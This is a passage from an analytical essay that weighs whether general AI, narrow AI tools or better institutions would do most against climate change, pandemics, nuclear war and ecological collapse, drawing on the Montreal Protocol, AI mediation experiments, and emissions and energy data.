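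Barnett makes a better argument against relying on tools in the discussion under the essay, where a reader suggested speeding up systems like AlphaFold while slowing down large language models. Barnett replied that AlphaFold would do much less for human health than general agents able to take over many kinds of work, because medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, which also needed an industry to liquefy helium on a large scale. Barnett thinks the usefulness of general agents is also what makes them risky, so nobody can remove the danger and keep all the benefit. This is a persuasive case that general agents would bring progress faster, but it does not show that specialised tools in each industry would fail to reach the same point later.

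The death toll has limited relevance to the four risks. Most of the 170,000 people who die each day die of age and illness, which is a reason to build AGI for medicine but weak evidence that AGI would prevent a war or a famine. Good narrow tools would also weaken the objection to delaying AGI. Bostrom accepts that if less advanced AI or ordinary research produced effective treatments for ageing, it could make sense to postpone AGI considerably. People who expected to live much longer could wait while researchers made it safer.

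### Misuse and unforeseen dangers

Keeping an AI narrow protects people from an AI that pursues its own goals, but not from people who misuse it. A model as fluent in viral genomes as GPT-4 is in English would be narrow but extremely dangerous. Bostrom warns that specialised systems could spread the ability to make biological weapons or enable vast swarms of autonomous drones before AGI is in use, and he sees this as a reason to keep any pause short.

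Aguirre takes the danger of misuse seriously, and his answer to whether people can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe". He notes that a rich criminal can already try to hire chemists to make a new chemical weapon, but it is hard to assemble such a team and persuade its members to commit an obvious crime. An obedient AI would remove that difficulty. He thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough as long as companies control access to their systems. But users can strip the safeguards from models they can download and modify, so he wants strong restrictions on what developers release.

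He adds that it is hard to see how more powerful systems would help unless we put them in charge. That goes a little too far, since a stronger system might also find better defences. But misuse is a reason to build AGI only if AGI would help defenders more than attackers, and Amodei, who is otherwise hopeful, doubts that AI will do so for biological weapons. An AGI that criminals could use would also help them more than any narrow tool.

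Unforeseen dangers are harder to address under the strict view, but the looser views allow people to use existing general models to look for new dangers without giving the models the power to act. Forethought recommends forecasting systems partly for this purpose, since they would try to predict new technologies and their strategic effects. Better forecasts would also help people avoid reckless decisions, including building AGI too early. AGI would also bring surprises of its own.

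The hardest case is a future weapon so cheap that any small group could build it. Some people suspect that only a superintelligence, or a government equipped with one, could watch closely enough to stop every such group. Forethought proposes AI monitoring that would check for people building such weapons without exposing everything else people do. That might require far less than a superintelligence, but inspectors would need access to laboratories and computers in every country, including those whose governments least want to let them in.

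## The case that intelligence is not what is missing

Some writers think most large dangers persist because interests conflict, institutions are weak and building takes time. In their view, people already know roughly what to do about climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and ecological collapse. A better detector, for example, does not help inspectors whom a government refuses to admit. If this view is right, neither narrow nor general AI would remove the main obstacle, since both mainly offer more intelligence.

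### Politics and self-interest

In *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity*, written after a World Economic Forum meeting in Davos, the economist Nouriel Roubini complained that excitement about AI had distracted the delegates from much larger problems. He argues that politics has become too dysfunctional to deal with even the most obvious threats, including climate change and recurrent pandemics. If governments neglect obvious dangers, better predictions from AI may not change much.

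Roubini is not consistent about this. He thinks renewable energy is growing too slowly to matter much, and hopes that nuclear fusion will solve the climate problem if engineers can build a commercial reactor within 15 years. On that view, climate change is at least partly a problem of missing knowledge, and AI that sped up fusion research would help.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter in the AI ethics collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (edited by Flöther, Fay and Hoffmann, 2026), explains why some problems are hard to solve with intelligence alone. In a draft of the chapter, the author doubts that the promised benefits of superintelligence justify worsening climate change to build it sooner, because problems such as climate change involve a great many parties who habitually follow their own short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable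 to everyone and arrive in time, and there may be no such solution.

A cleverer negotiator could find a deal that would leave two disputing governments better off if neither has noticed it, but no negotiator can succeed if every possible deal leaves one of them worse off than no deal. In many real disputes, both sides know of a good deal but expect each other to cheat, so they need inspections and penalties more than ideas. People who hope for an AI peacemaker mostly assume that a good deal exists and that nobody has noticed it.

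The draft also claims there is no good reason to assume that a system fluent in language would develop scientific creativity, a doubt that now looks mistaken. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades (Matemáticas y sus fronteras 2026, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*). The argument about self-interest still holds, because a climate treaty, unlike a proof, needs consent to be valid.

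### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument that building and adopting things takes time. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but over decades.

They divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, people adopt the products, and then organisations, laws and habits adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not speed up the whole process by the same amount. Factories, for example, had to reorganise their work before they gained much from electric power.

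Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference illustrate the gap between access to generative AI and use of it. About 40 per cent of American adults were using it, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are from an early stage of adoption, and use has since grown. Radiology is a better long-run example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says this does not seem to be because radiologists still beat AI at any particular skill.

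In a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that individual users change slowly but predictably, whereas nobody can be sure when a rigid institution will reform. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems this causes are plain. They also argue that in very competitive fields, such as legal services, gains from AI tend to feed an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can write longer briefs, neither is much better off, and the same could be true of rival armies.

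Much of this overlaps with Amodei's list of limiting factors. The two sides differ mainly over whether a very capable system could find ways around these obstacles in a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor think it could not, because the obstacles lie outside the system and an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. The title of Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, summarizes this view.

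The argument applies unevenly to the four risks. Cutting emissions from heating or farming requires millions of households and farms to change what they do, so slow adoption matters a great deal. Designing a vaccine requires only a few laboratories to adopt AI, though factories and clinics still have to deliver the result. People can also benefit from AI without using it. If software helps design a drought-resistant seed, the benefit to farmers depends on how fast the seed spreads, not on how fast they adopt AI.

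The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies. A change can be slow and still be different in kind. This is a fair criticism of the word "normal", but it does less to weaken the claim about the four risks, which depends only on AI's effects being gradual.

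Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). In a separate comparison that summer, a team of ten professionals led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction has not strictly failed, since the professionals tied with the bots, but it now looks unlikely to hold. Better forecasts would help with wars and outbreaks only if governments acted on them, and Roubini doubts they would.

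Narayanan and Kapoor also qualify their position, conceding in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. Narayanan's conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) says the framework holds unless and until that happens. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace, but they treat each bottleneck as something to reform. If clinical trials would delay new drugs, for example, they ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators might change. This implies that more intelligence would help a good deal once somebody had fixed the institutions around it.

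### When technology makes agreement easier

Supporters of AI can answer that a technical advance sometimes removes a political obstacle. Suppose ten equal countries could each cut their pollution, and each cut is worth 10 to every one of the ten. If a cut costs 90, a group of countries gains only if all ten take part, because each then pays 90 and receives 100. If better technology lowers the cost to 30, any four countries gain by acting together, whatever the other six do, though each of the four would still be tempted to let the others pay. If the cost falls to 8, every country gains by acting alone, so they don't need a treaty.

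The best-known real case is the protection of the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap and stable gases, in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

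People disagree about whether the substitutes or the treaty came first. On one account, work on substitutes made the treaty possible. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had studied alternatives in the 1970s. In 1986 it announced its support for international limits and said it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation made them worth producing. It then had reason to welcome a ban that would move customers to new products it was well placed to sell.

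On the other account, the treaty created the market for CFC replacements. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, argued that governments set limits before the replacements were on sale, and that companies invested because they knew sales of CFCs would fall. DuPont had largely abandoned its search in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely and the alternatives looked expensive. HFC-134a, the main replacement in refrigerators and car air conditioners, did not reach commercial production until around 1990.

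The dates support Benedick's account for refrigeration but the first account for spray cans, since manufacturers already had cheap alternatives before the American ban. Overall, a believable prospect of substitutes made a modest treaty acceptable, the treaty made companies finish developing them, and governments then agreed to stricter limits.

This history gives some support to both sides. DuPont had chemists who could look for substitutes in 1980 but stopped paying them to do it, so it lacked a reason to use the intelligence it had. But a tool that had found good candidates in 1975 might have given governments a believable prospect of a substitute ten years earlier. A narrow tool could have been enough, because chemists could specify the compound they needed: one that cools well, is not flammable or toxic, and breaks down before it reaches the ozone layer.

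Ozone was also an unusually easy case. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American government estimated that the benefits to its own citizens far exceeded the costs. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which reduced the temptation to let others pay, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries to comply. Even so, the HFCs that replaced many CFCs were strong greenhouse gases, and governments had to negotiate cuts to them in 2016. Cheap solar power may be having a similar effect on climate politics, though far more people earn their living from fossil fuels than ever did from CFCs. This effect is weakest for nuclear weapons, because each side cares about its relative strength and both can use a cheaper technology.

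### AI as a mediator

AI might also help people to agree without changing what the agreement requires them to give up. Reaching agreement is slow even among people who are not enemies. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how American doctors, patients and officials rewrote the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The new formula weighed ten factors and was widely praised, but the process took 20 years.

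Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, and several of them had built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They tested it in experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom and reported the results in *Science* in 2024. Participants worked in small groups on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion and reasons.

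One language model then drafted possible group statements, for instance 32 of them. A second model used each person's paragraph to predict how they would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose the best ones. The participants ranked those drafts and criticized the winner. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and after another vote participants chose between the original winner and the winning revision. Each question took about 15 minutes.

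*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That lead is modest, but the AI wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and groups were less divided after the exercise than before it. The simulated election did more than the drafting to win approval. On average, the first statements gave majorities and minorities weight in proportion to their size, and the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more. In a further test with a demographically representative sample, opinions converged on some topics but not all.

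Tessler and colleagues regard speed, fairness and scale as more important than beating human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may work against real deliberation, in which people are free to go on disagreeing. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, points out that although an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, people still have to find time to read, write and come back to the discussion.

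Only part of this success would carry over to rival states. The participants had little to gain by lying about their views, whereas governments routinely hide what they would accept. Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings to scores for strength of feeling because people could exaggerate their scores to gain influence, but a government could still misreport its preferences in a ranking. A voting rule also makes little sense between two nuclear powers, since either can walk away. And unlike a group statement about the voting age, which commits nobody to anything, an arms treaty has to last even when each side suspects the other of cheating.

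The method looks more promising for climate conferences, where nearly 200 governments negotiate a single text, and for disputes within countries, such as those over carbon taxes or where to build wind farms. Agreement at home could widen the range of treaties a leader can sign. A tool in Aguirre's sense could do this work, since the Habermas Machine adapts general language models to one task and makes no decisions.

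AI could also improve weak institutions by informing voters. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* cites research by Snyder and Strömberg, who found that where American newspapers covered politicians more closely, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less along party lines, and legislators worked harder. This is good evidence that information can improve government, but the research did not test AI, and a well-informed public may still want other countries to bear the costs of addressing global risks.

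### What each position predicts

The three positions differ on how much delay would remain if a perfect technical answer arrived tomorrow. Supporters of general AI expect little delay, and think the missing answers are too broad for narrow tools to find. Supporters of narrow tools also expect good answers to matter, but think people with specialised systems can find them. People who think intelligence is not what is missing expect most of the delay to remain.

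If a technical advance clearly and sharply reduced one of the four risks without new institutions or agreements, that would be evidence against the third position. A case where good tools were widely available and the risk stayed much the same would support it, unless a more general system could have removed the remaining obstacle. Each position may be right about some of the four risks and wrong about others.

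| Risk | General AI is necessary | Narrow tools are enough | Intelligence is not what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Emissions fall fast only once general AI speeds up research and engineering across the whole economy | Specialised systems for materials, power grids and forecasting supply most of the useful advances | Clean technology exists, and permits, construction, finance and politics set the pace |
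| Pandemics | Defence against new engineered pathogens needs broad, fast research that separate tools cannot match | Tools for screening, detection and vaccine design provide most of the protection | Trials, factories, funding and distribution decide how many people die |
| Nuclear war | AI advisers find settlements that human diplomats miss | Better warning and verification remove much of the danger | The risk follows relations between rival governments, and AI gives both sides new advantages |
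| Ecological collapse | Saving ecosystems depends on understanding and redesigning food production across many fields | Monitoring and better farming technology are enough to slow the losses | Monitoring improves while the damage continues, because those who profit from it do not bear the cost |

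## Climate change

Scientists measure both climate change and progress against it in tonnes of gas, so claims about AI's contribution are easier to check here than for the other three risks.

### Emissions and expected warming

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what governments have promised with what their climate targets require. It estimates 2025 greenhouse gas emissions at 58.4 gigatonnes (Gt, or billions of tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), according to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). CO2e converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause about the same warming over a century. Emissions barely changed between 2024 and 2025. They grew by about 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade, half the earlier rate. In that decade 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 Gt,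 while 124 countries added 7.2 Gt.

Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels makes up most of the total. It will probably fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 Gt, according to *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), an annual account by the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists. The group attributes the fall to the growth of solar and wind power and to the war in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies, so part of the fall may not last. Total carbon dioxide emissions still rose, from 42.8 to 43.3 Gt, because emissions from peat fires and damaged forests increased.

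UNEP thinks it is too late to keep warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. In its most ambitious remaining pathway, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then comes back down by 2100. In a second pathway, warming peaks just below 2°C. The table compares the emissions cuts each pathway requires with those governments have pledged, all measured from 2025.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
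| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% | 69% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% | 37% |
| Pledged | 5–8% | 11–15% | |

Even if governments keep every pledge, they will make at most a third of the cuts that the first pathway requires by 2035. UNEP expects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments carry out their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

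Both figures are well below 4°C, the level above which RAND's researchers thought a global catastrophe possible. But they are central estimates, and the climate may respond more strongly than scientists expect. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, gave a best estimate of 2.7°C of warming in the last two decades of the century under a middling emissions path that resembles current policies, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. On that basis, the chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 is probably a few per cent at most.

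The chance would be higher if governments abandoned their policies, and warming would not stop in 2100. UNEP also warns that exceeding 1.5°C raises the risk of irreversible changes, including the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic currents that warm Europe, according to Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026). Scientists are unsure how much warming would trigger each of these. Climate change will almost certainly do enormous harm, but it is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by itself, and much less likely to cause human extinction.

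### Technology that is already cheap

Switching to clean electricity could eliminate about 60 per cent of global emissions, mainly from power stations and road vehicles, at little or no extra cost. This estimate comes from the Energy Transitions Commission (2026), a coalition of leaders from energy, industry and finance. That is about 35 Gt of the 58.4 Gt total, more than the 26 Gt cut that UNEP's ambitious pathway requires by 2035. In principle, then, the world could make that entire cut with machines that companies already sell.

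The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that about 80 per cent of the world's solar and wind power costs less to generate than power from coal or gas would. Battery prices have fallen by 75 per cent in a decade, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* (2026). In 2025 about a quarter of new cars were electric, and renewables supplied 99 per cent of the growth in the world's electricity generation.

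The obstacle is deployment, most clearly in the electricity grid. The Energy Transitions Commission counts about 375 gigawatts (GW) of renewable projects and 455 GW of batteries waiting for permits or grid connections in Europe, and roughly 2,300 GW of projects waiting for connections in the United States. These queues exaggerate the shortage of grid capacity, because developers often apply for several sites and build on only one. But the shortage is real, and in the first half of 2026 China had to waste nearly a tenth of its wind and solar output because the grid could not carry it.

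Narrow AI can help with some of this. Grid operators usually limit the current in a power line to what it could safely carry on a hot, still day. Wind cools the line, so on most days it could carry more. Operators can work out how much more with software that predicts the line's temperature from sensors and weather forecasts. In the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), Fatih Birol, the agency's head, writes that widespread use of AI tools could free huge amounts of transmission capacity without new lines. Engineers also have to model how each new project would affect the grid, and in 2025 PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, began working with Google on AI to speed this up. Neither tool removes the need to get permission to build lines across private land.

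Nuclear power takes the longest to permit and build. The IEA finds that a new reactor takes about a decade to build, after three to eight years of permitting. In Europe and North America, projects that began this century have taken more than 20 years on average. China has kept its average below six years, which the IEA attributes largely to repetition. China's advantage came more from steady orders and practice than from any discovery. Two designs account for 88 per cent of the reactors it is building now, whereas Western companies stopped building reactors in the 1990s and lost much of their skilled workforce.

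Poor countries face a different problem, the cost of borrowing. A solar farm needs no fuel, so nearly all of its cost comes at the start, and the price of its electricity depends largely on the interest rate. If a developer borrows an amount *C* at interest rate *r* and repays it in equal instalments over *n* years, each instalment is *Cr*/(1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). For a solar farm that costs $1,000 per kilowatt, lasts 25 years and generates 1,800 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt each year, the repayments add 3.9 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour at 5 per cent interest and 7.1 cents at 12 per cent. A gas plant costs less to build and spreads its fuel bill over its lifetime, so high interest rates raise the cost of its electricity less.

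Solar power costs more in countries with high interest rates, even with the same sunlight and panels. Lenders charge more there because they worry about unstable currencies, unreliable buyers and changes of government. Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into 'Catastrophic Warming'* (2025) quotes a complaint that developing countries face "crippling capital costs" and receive only a fraction of global investment. India has the cheapest renewable power in the world, according to the Energy Transitions Commission, but installs it nine times more slowly than China. AI might judge the risk of a loan more accurately, but a guarantee from a development bank would lower the interest rate more directly.

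Politics also slows deployment, though perhaps less than expected. Since January 2025, developers in the United States have cancelled 21 GW of clean energy projects as the federal government turned against them, and additions of fossil-fuel capacity have risen by 71 per cent. But the growth of renewable power slowed by only 2 per cent. As with the substitutes for ozone-destroying gases, a technology that is cheap enough can keep spreading even when a government opposes it.

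For this larger share of emissions, a perfect technical solution tomorrow would do little to shorten the delay, because the remaining obstacles are mostly physical limits and the difficulty of reaching agreement, with some shortage of skilled labour.

### Heavy industry, aviation and carbon removal

The other 40 per cent of emissions, about 23 Gt, come from sources such as steel, cement, ships, aircraft and farming. Clean alternatives either cost more or barely exist outside trials. Companies have announced roughly 1,000 clean industrial projects worldwide, but have made a final decision to invest in fewer than a fifth of them.

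Most steelmakers, for example, use coal to strip the oxygen from iron ore. Hydrogen can do the same job and leave water instead of carbon dioxide, but the IEA estimates that steel from the first plants to use it will cost 20 to 145 per cent more than usual to produce. ArcelorMittal, one of the largest steelmakers, shelved its plans for such plants in Germany despite a government offer of €1.3 billion. Capital grants like this one do not help much because the main expense is energy.

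Clean hydrogen costs more than burning fossil fuels directly, partly because producers must use energy to split water or capture carbon dioxide. The IEA calculates that where natural gas is cheap, governments would have to charge more than $550 per tonne of carbon dioxide to make hydrogen from water competitive. Better equipment could narrow this gap, but no discovery can eliminate the need for energy to split water.

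Scientists could close a price gap like this by finding a cheaper process, or governments could close it by charging for pollution. People who expect politics to fail therefore have good reason to put their hopes in research. Some start-ups are developing cement made without limestone, which releases carbon dioxide when heated, and ways to make iron with electricity alone. The IEA thinks these are unlikely to win large market shares within a decade, but could transform their industries by mid-century if they work.

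Carbon removal is further behind. UNEP's ambitious pathway requires removing about 320 Gt of carbon dioxide from the air this century. Planting forests can provide some of this. Newer methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, currently remove about 2 million tonnes a year, which offsets less than 30 minutes of global fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. Removing 320 Gt over 50 years would mean 6.4 Gt a year, about 3,000 times what the newer methods remove now.

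Only about one molecule of air in 2,300 is carbon dioxide, and thermodynamics implies that separating a tonne of it requires at least about 120 kilowatt-hours. Filtering out 6.4 Gt a year would therefore need at least 780 terawatt-hours (TWh), well above the 485 TWh that all the world's data centres used in 2025. Actual machines need roughly ten times the minimum or more. Better chemistry could reduce this considerably, but even a perfect machine would need a great deal of clean power, and somebody would have to pay for removal that benefits everyone.

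### AI in the search for materials and fusion power

Narrow AI already helps researchers look for better materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had generated 2.2 million new crystal structures, and it classed about 380,000 of them as likely to be stable. Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of them. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined some of the proposals and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. A list of stable crystals is a reasonable start, but a battery material must also conduct well, survive thousands of charges and be cheap to make by the tonne, and testing those properties takes laboratory work and time.

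A fusion reactor would generate power by joining light atomic nuclei, without producing carbon dioxide or long-lived, highly radioactive waste. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, and by April 2025 it had got 4.1 times as much. However, the lasers drew far more energy from the grid than they delivered. Also in 2025, machines in China and France held plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, stable for 17 and 22 minutes respectively.

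AI has helped control the plasma in fusion reactors. In 2022, DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory reported that a trained program could adjust a reactor's magnets to hold the plasma in different shapes. In 2024, researchers at Princeton reported a program that predicted a damaging instability about 300 milliseconds in advance and steered the plasma away from it. Both are narrow systems with a clear measure of success.

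Better control does not solve fusion's fuel problem. Most fusion designs need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. The IEA puts the world's stock at 25 to 30 kilograms, and a single power plant might need 10 kilograms to start up. Engineers plan to make more from lithium inside the reactor, but the methods are at an early stage, and proving them requires building test equipment and exposing it to a working reactor. ITER, the largest fusion experiment, does not expect to reach its main energy goal until 2039. Private companies hope to run demonstration plants by the mid-2030s.

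AI had not noticeably reduced emissions through new materials or fusion by the time of the IEA's 2026 assessment, which concluded that the extent of its real-world impact on energy innovation "remains to be seen". Because energy discoveries usually take decades to reach the market, this is weak evidence that AI isn't useful in research, but stronger evidence that it won't help much by 2035.

### What existing AI tools could save

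Tools that companies can already buy offer quicker but smaller savings. Software that adjusts heating and cooling can cut a building's energy use by around 10 per cent, and better routes and driving can save 5 to 10 per cent of a vehicle's fuel. AI can also find leaking gas wells from satellite data and help cement plants choose a better fuel mix. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that widespread use of such applications could reduce carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, excluding any breakthroughs that AI might bring.

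UNEP's ambitious pathway needs a 45 per cent cut from 58.4 Gt by 2035, or about 26 Gt. The tools would supply about 5 per cent of that cut, and 10 per cent of the roughly 14 Gt cut needed for the pathway that stays below 2°C. These shares are rough because the IEA's figure covers only carbon dioxide, while UNEP's covers all greenhouse gases. Counting the methane saved by repairing leaks would raise them somewhat. However, the IEA compares 2035 with a future in which fewer companies adopt the tools, while UNEP measures from 2025, so some of the saving would only offset growth in emissions.

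UNEP also calculates that every 200 Gt of carbon dioxide raises peak warming by about 0.1°C. If the tools cut emissions by 1.4 Gt a year for a decade, they would prevent less than a hundredth of a degree of warming. The reduction is still worthwhile, since many of the applications also save money, but it is far from a solution.

The savings may not appear. The IEA warns that current momentum is not enough to ensure widespread adoption, and that without the right conditions the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. Savings can also lead to new consumption. For example, if self-driving cars make travel easier, people may switch to them from trains and buses, and emissions could rise.

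The IEA returned to the subject in 2026 and surveyed energy companies about what held them back. The most common obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Others included scattered data, worries about privacy and cyberattacks, and equipment with no digital connection. Policies that make electricity data openly available cover only about 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption.

The result partly supports both camps that put their hopes in AI. A skills shortage is a labour shortage, and a general system that could install, adjust and explain specialised software would ease it. The models of late 2026 can already do much of that work, so the shortage is a better argument for current general AI than for AGI. But these models cannot force a utility to share its data or replace a boiler that has no sensors.

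AI could also increase the demand for energy by making economies grow faster. The IEA estimates that this effect could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, and that well-documented AI applications could save about 3 per cent of the energy that consumers use. The two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the savings and the extra demand could roughly cancel out. The IEA says that energy policies and technologies matter much more than either.

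### The emissions of AI itself

The electricity used by data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, or 0.5 per cent of emissions from burning fuel. This figure covers all computing, including video streaming and file storage, but excludes building construction and backup generators. The IEA's 2026 projections show data centres' electricity use roughly doubling from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, and their emissions reaching about 350 million tonnes in 2035.

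If widely adopted, the energy-saving applications would save 1,400 million tonnes, about four times what data centres would emit. If hardly anyone adopted them, data centres could easily emit more than the tools saved. Data centre emissions are also more certain than the savings, because companies are already building the data centres, whereas the savings depend on decisions that millions of firms and households have yet to make. In the United States, data centres account for half of all new clean energy contracts, but they are also the main cause of growth in fossil-fuel power capacity.

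The comparison assumes that the AI that saves energy is the same AI that uses it. The analyst Ketan Joshi tested that assumption in *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026). He collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions from eight prominent sources, including chapters of the IEA's 2025 report and documents from Google and Microsoft. For each claim, he recorded the type of AI involved and the best evidence offered. Campaign groups commissioned the work, including Beyond Fossil Fuels, which opposes coal, oil and gas.

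Of the 154 claims, 150 concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as programs that predict wind speeds or recognise objects in satellite images. The other four concerned consumer generative AI, meaning general tools like ChatGPT, and all came from a Microsoft document published in 2023. Joshi found no case in which such tools had verifiably led to a substantial cut in emissions. He cites a projection by Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, that generative AI will use 6 to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030.

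Much of the evidence was weak, even for the traditional systems. About 26 per cent of the claims cited published academic research, 29 per cent cited company publications and 36 per cent cited nothing. Joshi traced one widely repeated claim, that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030, from Google to a consulting firm's blog post, which relied on the firm's experience with clients. Some of the IEA's examples cited company websites that contained no data.

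Joshi did not examine the models behind large estimates such as the IEA's, though weak examples are a reason to doubt those estimates. His categories also favour his conclusion a little, since he counted a chatbot trained only on climate reports as traditional AI, along with 17 claims whose type was unclear. Claims made before late 2025 also could not cover what research agents have done since. Even so, the review supports a limited version of the case for narrow tools. The documented emissions cuts came from specialised systems, which companies could have built without building large general models.

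### Forecasting storms

AI also helps people live with the warming that is already certain, including through weather forecasting. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate, step by step, how air, heat and moisture move between them. An AI model skips most of those calculations and runs much faster, because it has learned from decades of past weather what usually follows from the present conditions. According to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, AI has made weather forecasts more accurate while reducing the computing power they need.

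AI has quickly improved hurricane forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's model now makes three-day forecasts as accurate, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported that, up to 6 September of the 2026 season, the model had predicted storm paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and had matched them on storm strength.

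Narrow AI has been very successful at weather forecasting. Forecasters can train models on a long record of past weather, score the predictions clearly, and test them against new weather every day. An extra day's warning gives a city more time to evacuate or a utility more time to move repair crews into place.

The number of lives a warning saves depends on what people can do with it. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed several thousand there in 2007. Forecasts had improved, but Bangladesh had also built concrete shelters and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to warn their neighbours. Better forecasts would have been much less useful without the shelters and volunteers. Forecasts also cannot protect farms from a slow rise in sea level.

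### What general AI might add

The strongest argument for general AI is that the alternatives fall short. Existing tools supply a small part of the necessary cuts, governments have pledged too little, and the harder emissions come from dozens of industries that each need a different solution. A general system could work on all of them at once. If it made clean steel, cement and aircraft fuel cheaper than the conventional versions, as Amodei hopes, companies would switch without a carbon price. Cheaper research would also help most where companies now invest least, because a process that nobody would spend ten years developing might be worth pursuing if an AI could develop it in a few weeks.

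General AI might also speed up construction. The IEA blames slow reactor building partly on the loss of skilled workers, and a world that electrifies its factories, cars and heating will need many more electricians and engineers. Robots directed by general AI could, in principle, build solar farms and power lines around the clock and copy the best methods from one site to the next. China's record suggests that repetition makes building faster. This would depend on robotics as well as intelligence, since a system that matches people at intellectual work may not be able to do physical work such as laying cable.

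Two things weaken this argument. First, it applies mainly to the 40 per cent of emissions that still lack cheap alternatives. Grids, permits and funding are holding up the cheap technologies for the other 60 per cent, and robots would speed up construction but not court appeals. Second, new processes have to replace existing equipment. Cars last about 15 years and steelworks for decades, so even if every new machine were clean from tomorrow, emissions would fall gradually unless owners scrapped working equipment early.

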